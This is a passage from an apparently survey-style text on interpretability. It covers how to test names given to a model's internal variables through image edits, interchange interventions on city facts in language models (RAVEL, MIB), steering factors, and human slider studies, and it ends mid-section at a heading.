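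CLIP may also be partly responsible. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) reports that vision models may still encode a concept from its surroundings after someone erases its pixels. If so, a "sports ball" feature that stays active on a photo of an empty tennis court might correctly reflect what CLIP encodes, but it would still mislead a reader who takes the name to mean that a ball is visible.

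A missing feature doesn't show that the model lacks the concept, either. For each attribute, Klotz and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the original embeddings. These classifiers matched the bird annotations far better than any of the CLIP autoencoders' features, so the embeddings contained attribute information that the autoencoders had not turned into nameable features.

### Features for other attributes

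TAPAScore doesn't penalise blocks that switch when their own attribute hasn't changed. Suppose a feature responds to yellow anywhere on a bird and belongs to the blocks for "yellow crown" and "yellow throat". If an edit turns only the crown yellow, both blocks switch on. The "yellow crown" block receives the maximum score, and the error in the "yellow throat" block doesn't affect TAPAScore. So a perfect TAPAScore doesn't rule out a clear violation of D1, the condition that a named variable depend on only one concept.

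This kind of error occurred with "orange upperparts". Three of the four photographs that most strongly activated the matched block showed birds with orange underparts instead.

Klotz and colleagues measure such errors separately. For every attribute that an edit was supposed to leave alone, they record whether its block switched in either direction. On average, 21% of these blocks switched for the birds and 12% for the everyday scenes. They call this drift low and conclude that it can't explain the high TAPAScores. That is plausible if the switches are random, because switches in opposite directions cancel out in TAPAScore.

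The figures are less reassuring for someone who wants to use the names. COCO has 80 kinds of object, so removing one leaves 79 that should stay as they were. If 12% of their blocks switch, the explanation changes for nine or ten of them. Features that mix concepts may not explain all of this drift. Blocks share features, so one switch can affect several names, and bird attributes overlap, so a yellow breast can also change the colour of the underparts. Unintended edits also account for some of the drift. But an average can't separate these causes.

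A response table like the one for the drawing would be more useful for naming, with a row for each edited attribute and a column for each block. Each cell would give the share of pairs in which the block switched, rather than "rises" or "falls". A person could then accept "yellow crown" only if its block responded much more to crowns than to throats. She could also see the results for individual attributes, which the average hides. A TAPAScore of 1 for the birds could mean that half the names work perfectly and the other half not at all.

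Even such a table would cover only the 43 of CUB's 312 attributes that the edits change. The names for the other 269 are based on matching alone.

### On, off and how much

This test cannot check D2, the condition that a variable rise or fall steadily with its concept. If a feature's activation increases from 0.01 to 5 when spots appear, the test counts no change because the feature was already on, but it counts an increase from 0 to 0.01 as a complete success. The first feature gets no credit even though it would satisfy D2 for a yes-or-no attribute such as "spotted breast".

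Klotz and colleagues discard the size of the activation because they don't want to reward a feature for separating two concepts by being weakly active for one and strongly active for the other. They also tried a matching method that uses the full activations. It was competitive on everyday scenes with small and medium dictionaries but nearly useless on the birds, and its blocks had lower TAPAScores on both. That comparison may favour their own method, however, because TAPAScore as they define it also depends only on whether features are on or off.

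Many bird attributes come in degrees. A breast can have three spots or fifty, and an activation of 5 in an explanation suggests more spots than an activation of 1. *ConceptScope* (2025) compares the strength of features with CLIP's estimate of how well an image fits a verbal label. This shows whether the two rise together across a collection of images, but CLIP is also a model, and its estimate can depend on context. Editing a photograph to add a few spots at a time would test the feature's response directly.

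The test also measures only how changes to the photograph affect the features. A feature may respond perfectly to spots even if it has no effect on the model's later calculations. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites findings from language models that directly changing a feature that responds to a concept may fail to control that concept. As a next step, Klotz and colleagues suggest changing the matched features and observing a classifier's predictions.

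### Other tests with changed images

Some researchers start with the variable and look for a name. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) have a language model propose a concept for a neuron. They then generate five images of that concept and measure how strongly the neuron responds. The language model uses the results to propose a better concept, and the process usually repeats for ten rounds. For one neuron, the name changed from "pool table" to "weightlifting". On average, a quarter of the final names came from these proposals rather than from the initial list of words.

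Zaigrajew and colleagues then tested some of the names by editing photographs. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the matching neuron's activation almost to zero. Measuring the full activation gives more detail than an on/off test, but each example removes only the named object. To show that the neuron means "steam train" and not "railway scene", someone would also have to remove the tracks and leave the train. They acknowledge that their image editor sometimes fails to remove the object or adds artefacts, so a surprising result could mean that either the name or the edit is wrong.

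*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) follows the effect of an image edit through to a model's decision. It changes a green traffic light to red in the front camera's image and keeps the car's past movements and intended route the same. A few autoencoder features change strongly, and the planned path changes from driving on to stopping. In a second example, an added stop sign shortens the path. The paper ranks the features by how much they change, so unlike TAPAScore it can reveal a response that nobody predicted. But it picks out features after seeing how they changed, and with many features some will always rank near the top. Two examples can suggest names, which then need testing on new images. They also don't show that the top-ranked features caused the planned stop, since the red light could have affected the path through other features.

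A test can also show which parts of an image cause a feature to activate. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) starts with a blank image, inserts pieces of the original, the most important first, and measures how quickly the feature's activation recovers. It finds that the pieces where a feature is most active are not always the ones that contribute most to its activation. This test would help with the tennis photographs, because a "sports ball" feature has the wrong name if its activation recovers when only the court is inserted. But one piece can contain several concepts, so the test can't determine whether a feature responds to "spotted" or "breast".

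*Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) pairs existing images instead of editing them. Ideally, the images in each pair would differ only in one concept, such as a handwritten 2 and a handwritten 3 in the same style, but such pairs rarely exist. The paper therefore takes equal numbers of images of each kind and pairs them so that the total distance between their embeddings is as small as possible. The images have no editing artefacts, but they match only approximately. The method also assumes that images with similar embeddings are similar in every other respect. If the embedding ignores stroke width, for example, the method may pair a thin 2 with a thick 3.

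## Facts about cities inside language models

The tests with bird photographs change the input and record how the variables change. To find out whether a variable also affects what the model does, a researcher has to change the variable, leave the input alone and check the output. Language models suit this test because they answer in words. If "country" is the right name for a variable, changing it should change the country the model gives for Paris, but not the language it gives.

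*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides a dataset for such tests. It lists about 3,500 cities with their country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone, and includes 150 templates for prompts such as "Paris is in the continent of". It has similar lists of Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations.

### Giving Paris the country of Tokyo

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of numbers for each token at each of its layers. In Llama2-7B, the model that Huang and colleagues tested, each list has 4,096 numbers. Researchers in this field often call these numbers *neurons*. Swapping a variable between two cities goes like this:

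1. Give the model the text "Tokyo is a large city" and record the value of the candidate variable at the last token of "Tokyo" in one layer.
2. Give the model a prompt that asks for the country of Paris.
3. When the calculation reaches the same layer, replace the variable's value at the last token of "Paris" with the recorded one.
4. Let the remaining layers finish and note the answer.

This swap is an interchange intervention, as used in tests of causal abstraction. The text about Tokyo doesn't mention Japan, so the variable can supply the country only if the model has already derived it from the city's name. If the answer changes from "France" to "Japan", the variable both differs between the two cities and influences the answer. If the answer stays "France", the swap doesn't show whether the variable is the same for both cities or has no influence on the answer.

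The variable need not be a single neuron. Suppose a city's activation has only two neurons, a and b, and the later layers calculate the country from 0.6a + 0.8b and the language from −0.8a + 0.6b:

| | (a, b) | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (3, 4) | 5 | 0 |
| Tokyo | (2, 11) | 10 | 5 |
| Paris with Tokyo's country | (6, 8) | 10 | 0 |
| Paris with Tokyo's neuron b | (3, 11) | 10.6 | 4.2 |

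To change only the country, the researcher moves the activation for Paris along the direction w = (0.6, 0.8) until its country value matches Tokyo's:

new activation = h_Paris + (w · h_Tokyo − w · h_Paris) · w = (3, 4) + 5 · (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8)

Paris now has the country value for Japan but still has the language value for French. Replacing either neuron a or neuron b alone changes both values. In this example, no neuron could be called "country", although the model has a country variable.

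### Cause and isolation

Huang and colleagues score a candidate variable for an attribute A, such as the country, over many pairs of cities:

- **Cause** is the share of swaps after which the model gives the second city's value of A.
- **Iso**, for isolation, is the share of swaps after which the model still gives the first city's value of another attribute, averaged over all the other attributes.
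- **Disentangle** is (Cause + Iso) / 2.

For Paris and Tokyo with three attributes, the scores might look like this:

| Question about Paris | Wanted answer | Nothing swapped | Everything swapped | Candidate for "country" swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Japan | France | Japan | Japan |
| Continent | Europe | Europe | Asia | Asia |
| Language | French | French | Japanese | French |
| **Cause** | | 0 | 1 | 1 |
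| **Iso** | | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Disentangle** | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Unlike TAPAScore, Disentangle penalises changes to the wrong attributes. Leaving the model unchanged scores 0.5, as does replacing the whole activation, so that score is no evidence that anyone has found a variable.

### The results for Llama2-7B

For their experiments, Huang and colleagues chose 800 cities and 90 templates for which Llama2-7B gave the right answer 97.1% of the time. They compared several ways of finding a variable:

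- **Principal components** are the directions along which the activations vary most. A linear classifier picks the ones that help to predict the attribute.
- **Sparse autoencoder features** come from a dictionary of 16,384, and a linear classifier picks among them in the same way.
- **An adversarial probe** looks for directions whose removal makes the attribute hard to predict.
- **Masking** selects neurons by training on swaps.
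- **Distributed alignment search**, or DAS, trains directions on swaps, so it can find variables that are spread over many neurons.

For masking and DAS, they also tried a *multi-task* version whose training includes questions that should keep their answers. These are the scores for cities that the methods had not seen in training, in per cent:

| Method | Cause | Iso | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|
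| Principal components | 42.2 | 35.2 | 38.7 |
| Adversarial probe | 46.2 | 51.6 | 48.9 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 23.7 | 81.9 | 52.8 |
| Masking | 61.0 | 52.6 | 56.8 |
| Masking, multi-task | 59.9 | 63.8 | 61.8 |
| DAS | 73.0 | 51.3 | 62.1 |
| DAS, multi-task | 57.1 | 89.8 | 73.4 |

Changing nothing would score roughly 48.5, since Iso would equal the model's accuracy of 97.1% and Cause would be close to zero. The autoencoder features scored only about four points higher. Their Iso was high mostly because the swaps had little effect on any answer. For example, the features for "language" had an Iso of 91.8% and a Cause of 5%.

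Multi-task training made DAS much better at leaving other attributes alone, but it also made the swaps fail more often. Even the best method failed to produce the intended answer in over 40% of cases. The outcome also depended on the prompt's wording. The multi-task DAS variable for language had a Cause score of 51.7% for new cities, but only 20% for familiar cities with new prompts.

Such a test needs new cities because a method can memorise the old ones. Linear classifiers predicted every attribute of familiar cities almost perfectly from one layer's activations, but for new cities their accuracy was 96% for the continent, 78% for the country and 18% for the latitude. A name that fits in one layer also may not fit in an earlier one. The Iso of the country variable rose from about 0.5 to 0.8 between layers 8 and 16.

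The comparison put the autoencoder at a disadvantage. Masking and DAS were trained on the swaps themselves, whereas the autoencoder's features were selected using a classifier, based on how well they predicted an attribute. Swapping features also requires rebuilding the activation from the dictionary, which introduces errors.

### A city in Japan and Europe

Iso requires Paris to stay in Europe after its country has changed to Japan. This requirement is odd because the country determines the continent for nearly every city. A model that computed the continent from the country would answer "Asia" after the swap, and its country variable would get a lower Iso score, even though a person might expect that answer.

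A low Iso can have two causes. The variable may mix country and continent, or it may be a clean country variable that later layers use to work out the continent. These cases call for different names but give the same score. Iso is computed as if a city's attributes could be changed separately, like the colour and size of the drawn object.

The experiments suggest that most attributes are separable in this sense. With ordinary DAS, swapping the "continent" variable also changed the time zone 62% of the time, but multi-task training reduced such side effects to a low level. Country and language remained difficult to separate, as did latitude and longitude. All five supervised methods had trouble with these pairs, so the difficulty is more likely to come from the model than from the methods. This doesn't show whether the model has one variable for both attributes in a pair or derives one from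 the other.

### The 2025 benchmark

*MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for finding a model's internal mechanisms on fixed data, which includes the cities. It keeps three attributes (continent, country and language) and uses newer models, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Half the prompts are about the swapped attribute and half are about another one, and the score is the share of answers that are as expected. Because the benchmark uses only prompts that the model answers correctly, changing nothing in the model would score 50%, or somewhat more if some pairs of cities share a value.

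They used the same masking method to select neurons, principal components and autoencoder features, so the comparison between these is fairer than in 2024. The autoencoders were published ones, trained by other researchers. The table gives the score in the best layer, in per cent, for continent, country and language in that order:

| Method | Gemma-2 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 85, 67, 70 | 83, 64, 70 |
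| Neurons | 71, 65, 58 | 80, 59, 64 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 72, 56, 59 | 72, 57, 57 |
| Principal components | 70, 53, 56 | 74, 54, 57 |
| Whole activation | 62, 57, 56 | 62, 53, 57 |

DAS did best throughout. Autoencoder features beat plain neurons twice, by one point each time, and lost the other four comparisons by two to nine points. Averaged over the layers, neurons did better in all six comparisons. For the country in Gemma-2, the features did slightly worse than swapping the whole activation. Autoencoders are attractive for name transfer mainly because their features seem easier to name than neurons, but on this task the features were no better than neurons at controlling the named concept.

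DAS has an advantage over autoencoders because it trains on the answers it should produce. It starts with the name "country" and constructs a variable to fit, which an autoencoder can't do. Its lead over neurons is more informative, because masking trains on the same kind of swaps. That lead suggests that the models spread these attributes over many neurons, as in the example with a and b.

Failure to find a variable can also mean it doesn't exist. The benchmark includes two-digit addition, where a person would expect a variable for "carry the one". If the carry in 17 + 25 = 42 is replaced with the carry from 30 + 47, which is zero, the answer should become 32. No method reliably produced such changes, and the results for Gemma-2 were at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no such variable, or may have it in a form these methods can't detect.

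All these scores are easier to judge when compared with the score for doing nothing. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) reports that score for another of the benchmark's tasks, in which GPT-2 has to complete a sentence with the right person's name. For one variable, doing nothing scored 33.3%, a random set of directions 40.5%, swapping the whole vector 77.2% and DAS 79.0%. Swapping the whole vector therefore scored almost as high as DAS. For the other variable, doing nothing scored 100% because the right answer never changes.

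### Newer scores

Later in 2025, two extensions of DAS did much better on the cities. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report that a method that passes the features through a simple non-linear function had best-layer scores of 89% for the continent, 79% for the country and 79% for the language in Llama-3.1. A more flexible version with a small added network did no better on this task.

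Arad and colleagues warn that flexible methods can find variables the model doesn't have, as Sutter and colleagues showed with untrained networks. The gain of about 15 points for the country may therefore come from a better description of the model, from computing done by the method, or from both. A useful control would be to assign the cities to countries at random and check whether the method can find a variable for these false facts too. If it can, its success with the true facts is weaker evidence about the model.

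Researchers who design autoencoders still use the city test, often through a collection of tests called SAEBench. Comparing results across papers requires care because they use the same terms differently. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes SAEBench using "disentangle" to mean the score for leaving the other attribute alone and "isolation" to mean the combined score, which reverses the original usage.

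These newer results don't suggest an easy fix. *C²R* (2026) trains autoencoders to split concepts less often, but their features control attributes only about as well as those of ordinary autoencoders, so splitting is probably not the only obstacle. The number of features may be another. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) used masking to select features for RAVEL's attributes and ended up with 2,828 from one type of autoencoder and 12,900 from another. Even if each attribute accounts for only part of the total, hundreds of features are far from the single nameable variable that autoencoders seemed likely to provide.

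### Responding without controlling

To explain why a variable that responds to a concept may fail to control it, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, split the variable's effect on the output into three factors. They measure how strongly a model expresses a concept by the total probability of the next tokens that belong to it. For "green", these might include "green" and "emerald". If someone moves the activation h a small step along a direction v, this probability changes by approximately

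σ_p(Jv) · σ_p(r) · Corr_p(r, Jv)

Here J describes how changes in h affect the model's score for each possible token, so Jv lists the changes that the step causes. The list r has a 1 for every token that expresses the concept and a 0 for the rest. σ_p is the standard deviation and Corr_p the correlation, both weighted by the current probabilities p. Shafran and Geva name the factors as follows:

- **Capacity**, σ_p(Jv), is how much the step affects the output at all.
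- **Responsiveness**, σ_p(r), is how easily the concept's probability can change in this context.
- **Alignment**, Corr_p(r, Jv), is whether the step favours the concept's tokens over others. This is different from concept alignment.

Suppose the next token can only be "green", with a probability of 50%, or "blue" or "red", with 25% each. Responsiveness is then 0.5, and four directions might have these effects:

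| Change in the scores for green, blue, red | Capacity | Alignment | Effect on "green" |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1, −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| +0.01, −0.01, −0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.005 |
| 0, +1, −1 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| −1, +1, +1 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |

The effect is a rate, so a step of 0.1 in the first direction raises the probability of "green" by about 0.05. Any of the four directions could respond perfectly to green objects mentioned in the text. But in the later layers, the second direction has almost no effect, the third affects only the choice between blue and red, and the fourth makes the answer "green" less likely.

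Responsiveness depends on the context, not on the direction. It equals √(q(1 − q)), where q is the total probability of the concept's tokens, so it is 0.5 when q is 50% but only about 0.1 when q is 1% or 99%. After "People in Paris speak", for example, names of countries have almost no probability, so changing the country variable may have no visible effect. To find out whether the variable controls the country, a researcher has to use a prompt that asks about the country.

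Shafran and Geva tested the factors in four models (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) with 50 concepts, ranging from expressions of trust to geographic locations. For each concept, they had another model write texts with and without it, and took the difference between the average activations as the concept's direction. They then moved activations along these directions in 16,000 passages of web text and measured the change in the concept's probability. For each factor, they compared the highest quarter of cases with the lowest:

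| Factors | Change in the concept's probability |
|---|---|
| All high | Largest increase |
| Only capacity low | 84% smaller |
| Only responsiveness low | 95% smaller |
| Only alignment low | Can become a decrease |
| All low | Practically none |

Some of this follows from the formula, since a product is small whenever one of its factors is small and the others don't compensate. But the formula is exact only for tiny steps, and the experiment shows that it is still useful for larger ones. The percentages also depend on comparing the extreme quarters.

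The separate measurements help explain why control fails. Capacity was concentrated in the equivalent of about 23 to 47 directions, depending on the model, or roughly 1% of those available, so a direction chosen because it detects a concept can easily lie mostly outside them. When steps were moderate enough to keep the text fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to the 2.5% of tokens that were already the most probable.

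The best direction for promoting a concept also changed from one passage to another. When Shafran and Geva moved such a direction to a new passage, it kept less than a tenth of the alignment of the locally best direction in early layers and at most 40% in later layers. So to call a variable "green" because it controls the answer, someone has to repeat the test in many contexts, just as she had to test V5 = c · s at several sizes.

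Even within one prompt, the effect of moving an activation depends on the token where it is moved. For the text "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", Shafran and Geva moved the activation along the "green" direction at different tokens. Capacity was highest at the last token, but alignment there was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". The step at "green" had a 3.2 times larger effect on the probability of answering "green" than the step at the last token, although it came seven tokens earlier.

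They also trained classifiers to detect each concept, once in the usual way and once using only directions with high capacity. The restriction lowered the median accuracy from 93.8% to 90.4%. They then used the classifiers' directions to steer the text towards the concept, and gave the text a combined score for how well it expressed the concept and how fluent it was. The restriction raised the median score by 17% for Llama and 118% for Gemma. Two variables can thus respond to a concept almost equally well but differ greatly in how well they control it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) makes the same point about autoencoder features.

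As with the causal links between temperature and colour, whether a named variable has to control the model's answer depends on how people use the name. "Country" may be a fair name for a variable that people use only to read what information the activation contains, but if they use the variable to explain why the model gave an answer, it also has to control that answer.

### Copying names to another model

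Testing every variable of every new model would take a lot of work, so *Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025) copies names from a model whose features already have them. The method runs both models on the same 500,000 pieces of text and looks for the rotation that best matches the new model's activations to the named features, which come from an autoencoder for Gemma 2. In a test on 454 features of Llama 3.1, it nearly always ranked the right feature first. But if a name is wrong in the first model, the method copies the mistake. Suppose a feature called "chess" responds to all board games. Even a perfect match would give the name "chess" to the board-game direction in every model that gets its names from this source. This is a real risk because a language model wrote the original labels. The test on 454 features wouldn't reveal the error, because it depends on matching activations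 and not on whether the original labels are right. A steering test could reveal it, because another language model judges whether the steered text expresses the named concept. However, Puri and colleagues ran that test for only ten concepts, and a text about chess and other board games might still pass. Copied names are best treated as guesses, to be checked by changing the concept in the new model's input and the variable inside the model.

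## Tests with human users and their own vocabularies

Most of the tests so far have used annotations in place of a person who assigns the names. A program can check whether a variable responds to colour alone, but not whether a person would recognise colour in it. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) gave people direct control of models' internal variables and measured how well they could use them.

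### Rebuilding an image with sliders

Their models can turn a list of variables back into an image. A participant sees a starting image, a target image and a slider for each variable, and the task goes like this:

1. The participant moves a slider, and the starting image changes at once.
2. A number on the screen shows how closely the two images agree.
3. The question counts as solved when the agreement reaches 90%, or 75% for handwritten digits.
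4. After 30 seconds of active but unsuccessful trying (45 for digits), the participant may skip the question.

People can set the sliders one after another if they know what each one does, but otherwise they have to experiment. Ross and colleagues recorded how many questions people solved, how the remaining error changed over time, and how difficult people found the task.

They used dSprites and a collection called Sinelines, in which every curve is the sum of a straight line and a sine wave. For both, they built a reference model whose five variables are the true generative factors. They compared it with an ordinary autoencoder, which only learns to compress and redraw its inputs, and a *variational* autoencoder, whose training also tends to separate the factors. For each collection, 15 people recruited online did the task with all three models:

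| Collection | Model | DCI | Questions solved | Difficulty (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites | Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites | True factors | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Sinelines | Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Sinelines | True factors | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |

People did better with models that had higher DCI scores, which supports using these scores as a rough guide. But the two variational autoencoders had the same score, and people found one about as easy as the true factors and the other nearly as hard as the ordinary autoencoder.

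Interviews with three other participants suggest why. For the curves, slope and height each had their own slider, while for the sprites, two sliders moved the object diagonally. Treated as one block, these two sliders might deserve the name "position", but the participant who used them still found the diagonal movement confusing and had to experiment.

Even with the true factors, people failed a quarter of the dSprites questions, probably partly because the threshold was strict. If a white square 10 pixels wide is one pixel too far to the left, 110 pixels are white in at least one image and 90 are white in both, so the agreement is only 82%. The task therefore measures precision and patience as well as understanding.

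Ross and colleagues also tried a simpler test, in which people looked at example images and guessed whether one variable was low, medium or high. The test did not distinguish good models from bad ones. In one version with the curves, people were right 81% of the time for the ordinary autoencoder and 65% for the true factors. They could often match pictures without working out what the variable meant. Some true factors were also hard to see, such as the frequency of a sine wave, which has almost no visible effect when the wave is nearly flat. Whether a person can confirm a correct name may therefore depend on the values of the other factors.

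### The names people chose

In a test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with no known list of generative factors, 105 people recruited online each worked with one model. Participants solved 38% of the questions with an ordinary autoencoder that had five continuous variables, and 62% with a model that had the same number but was trained to make them statistically independent. They did best, at 73%, with a partly supervised model that had a separate control for the digit.

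These figures leave out everyone who solved none of the seven questions. In the versions with ten variables, only 42% of participants solved at least one question with the ordinary autoencoder, compared with 88% with the partly supervised model. Including the other participants would lower the reported rates from 35% and 71% to about 15% and 62%, so the difference between the models was probably larger than reported.

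In a separate study, ten computer science students thought aloud and could label the sliders. This comes closest to name transfer, because the students chose the words themselves. Some of the labels for the smaller models were:

| Model | Control | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Partly supervised | Digit | "number", "Digit", "Class", "digit" |
| Partly supervised | Slider 2 | "ccw", "LR Skew", "Rotation", "rotate", "skew rotate cw/ccw" |
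| Partly supervised | Slider 4 | "thickness", "Wide", "width", "horiz thickness somewhat" |
| Independent variables | Slider 1 | "thickness", "0-1", "closedness", "2-0" |

("Ccw" means counterclockwise.) The students largely agreed about the digit and slider 2. They agreed less about slider 4, and some used "thick" or "thickness" for slider 5 instead. For the ordinary autoencoder, no slider got more than one label. Agreement among five people is encouraging but doesn't prove a name is correct, since they may all have overlooked the same side effect.

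Participants who couldn't make sense of the sliders moved them one at a time and watched whether the agreement rose. One student said this took so little thought that they could hold a conversation while doing it. A solved question is therefore weak evidence of understanding unless the labels and interviews support it.

### Moving the variables instead of the concepts

The participants changed the machine's variables and watched the picture, whereas in name transfer one changes the concepts and watches the model's variables. The two directions can lead to different names.

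Take a model of the drawn object that has only V2 = 2s + 1 and V3 = c + s. To redraw the object, it has to work out the size as s = (V2 − 1)/2 and the colour as c = V3 − s:

| Action | V2 | V3 | Size s | Colour c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Move the V3 slider | 2 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Move the V2 slider | 2.4 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The V3 slider changes only the colour, so a participant would reasonably call it "colour". But V3 also rises when the object grows, so an explanation that reports a high V3 as "red" could be describing a large blue object. The V2 slider seems to mix size and colour, although V2 depends only on size. Linear DCI gave the same wrong result for these variables. If every factor has exactly one variable and no variable mixes factors, changing the variables and changing the concepts lead to the same names.

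The slider test shows how to control a drawing, but explanations contain readings of a model's variables, and a reader needs to know what made a reading high. The test also needs a model that can redraw its input, and it would be hard to use with the thousands of features in a large sparse autoencoder. Ross and colleagues suspect that even 100 variables may be too many for people to interpret unless only a few matter at a time.

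### Whose meaning the labels have

If five students can disagree about "thickness", labels collected from strangers may not match what a particular expert means by the same word. Suppose one crowd worker calls an object "red" when its colour c is at least 0.5, another when it is at least 0.6, and a third when it is at least 0.7. By majority vote, "red" starts at 0.6. An expert who uses the word only from 0.9 upwards would disagree with the vote on every object with a colour between 0.6 and 0.9, or 30% of objects if colours are evenly spread. Hiring more workers like these would make the vote more stable but would not bring it closer to the expert's meaning.

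In *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato and colleagues consider possible sources of labels. Crowd workers usually lack the knowledge for tasks such as medical diagnosis. Labels gathered from online sources or language models may omit a concept that the user needs, or combine several people's meanings under one word. None of these sources guarantees that the labels match a specific person's concepts.

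The alternative is to ask that person, which takes up her time. Marconato and colleagues suggest training on general labels first and then adjusting the model with a few of her own. In the example this would be easy, because the variable already follows colour and only the cut-off is wrong. If she answers consistently, asking her about five well-chosen objects locates her cut-off to within about 0.03, since each answer halves the remaining range. But she might call an object "red" only if it is also glossy. If the general labels ignored gloss, the variable may contain no information about it, and moving the cut-off won't help.

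They also suggest asking her only about the concepts that match worst. To do this, a program must estimate how well each concept matches before she has labelled everything, and they leave that problem open.

### When a concept is missing

No amount of personal labelling helps with a concept the person doesn't have. Parisini and colleagues, whose flatworlder navigates by the distances to the two poles, propose a way to detect such a gap in *Concept frustration*. They compare two known concepts with an unnamed variable from a sparse autoencoder. The three are *frustrated* if

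sign(Z₁₂) ≠ sign(S₁ⱼ · S₂ⱼ)

Z₁₂ is the similarity between the two known concepts, and S₁ⱼ and S₂ⱼ are their similarities to the unnamed variable j. The flatworlder's two distances oppose each other, so Z₁₂ is negative. Both shrink with depth, so S₁ⱼ and S₂ⱼ are negative too, and their product is positive. Z₁₂ and this product have opposite signs, which suggests that depth is missing from the flatworlder's vocabulary.

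The similarities reflect only differences that affect the model's answer. For example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, so their ordinary similarity is 0. If only the first number affects the answer, this similarity is 1. Parisini and colleagues use a separate classifier to estimate which differences matter, relying mainly on inputs it is uncertain about. They simulated a flat Earth and a round Earth 50 times each. Their score was higher for the round Earth, while a score based on ordinary similarity didn't distinguish the two.

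A missing concept can also make names already in use less reliable. In 600 simulated datasets, concept bottleneck models predicted both the answers and the known concepts less accurately when the missing concept opposed the relations among the known ones (a "frustrated" task) than when it reinforced them. A model without named concepts did about equally well in both cases, so the frustrated tasks weren't simply harder.

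Parisini and colleagues then used real data and withheld a concept at first. To detect sarcasm in 28,000 headlines, they started with "positive sentiment" and "negative sentiment" and later added "intensity". To tell gulls from terns, they started with "white upperparts" and "gull-like shape" and later added "solid wing pattern". In both cases, the frustration between the first two concepts fell when they added the third. The evidence is thin because p was 0.0488 both times and the ten rounds of training and testing shared much of their data.

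Frustration is also a weaker condition than inconsistency. Strong wording can go with both praise and criticism, even though those two tend to exclude each other, and most readers would not find that puzzling. The score can point to a variable worth examining, but a study with people would have to show whether its absence confuses anyone. The researchers in these experiments already knew what the missing concept was, whereas a user would have only an unnamed variable.

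### Coining a word

One of the students working with the digits described a slider that had a clear effect but no agreed word for it. Hewitt and colleagues would invent one. They argue that calling a variable "sentiment" encourages people to assume it matches their own idea of sentiment, while a new label reminds them that they still have to learn what it means. They accept that a long description in ordinary words may always be possible, but it would be as inconvenient as describing a house every time someone wanted to mention one.

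Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the list of numbers that represents it. The training data are prompts containing the new word, each with a preferred response and a rejected one. The rest of the model stays the same, so prompts without the word give the same results as before.

They tried three words with Gemma, a language model from Google. The first was meant to make the model keep to a requested length. It had never done so for the long responses in their test, but with the new word it often did. The second was meant to make responses more varied. Without it, Gemma mostly chose 5 or 7 when asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, so 100 guesses had about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen number. Ten random guesses would have a 69% chance. The new word made the guesses much more varied.

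Training these two words teaches the model something people already understand. The third word carries information from the model to people, which is the direction that matters for naming variables. Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma rate its own responses, then trained the new word to stand for the difference between those it rated highest and lowest. Responses averaged 3.8 out of 5 when the prompt asked for "extremely" good ones in this sense, and 3.2 when it asked for "extremely not" good ones. Gemma refused a request for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" good. They note that Gemma often gave refusals its lowest scores, so the word reveals something about Gemma's standards.

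None of this shows that people can learn the meaning of a coined word. Hewitt and colleagues cite better evidence from chess, where Schut and colleagues (2023) taught four top grandmasters concepts extracted from the program AlphaZero. These experts were learning ideas just beyond what they already knew, and Hewitt and colleagues agree that a new word's meaning has to be something its user can grasp.

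If people can coin words, anyone could invent one for c + s, and V3 would match that concept perfectly. They could do the same for every variable, so a perfect match with an invented concept means nothing by itself. The person should first learn the word from examples, then predict how V3 will change when she turns the colour or size knob on new examples.

### Whether alignment is sufficient or necessary

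Marconato and colleagues accept that even with perfect alignment, a reader can misunderstand an explanation through inattention, confusion or too much information. They leave the design of better presentations to others. The digit study suggests that the amount of information matters. Students rated their understanding of the partly supervised model's variables at 3.6 out of 5 when the model had five variables and 2.4 when it had ten. But only five students judged each version, and the larger model's variables may also have been less clear.

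They also don't consider perfect alignment necessary. In their view, concepts and values that never appear in an explanation don't need to match, and the rest only need to match well enough. People often communicate successfully without fully agreeing on what their words mean. The acceptable size of a mismatch depends on the application.

There is probably no single score above which a match is good enough. A "colour" variable equal to c + 0.05s violates D1, but size can shift it by at most 0.05, which hardly matters to someone who wants to know whether an object is mostly red. If the model's last step multiplies the variable by 100, though, size alone can change the model's score by 5 points while the explanation attributes the change to colour. People found the variational autoencoder for the curves easy to use even though it was far from perfectly disentangled, but the one for the sprites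 was hard to use despite having the same DCI score.

### Defining interpretability by symmetries

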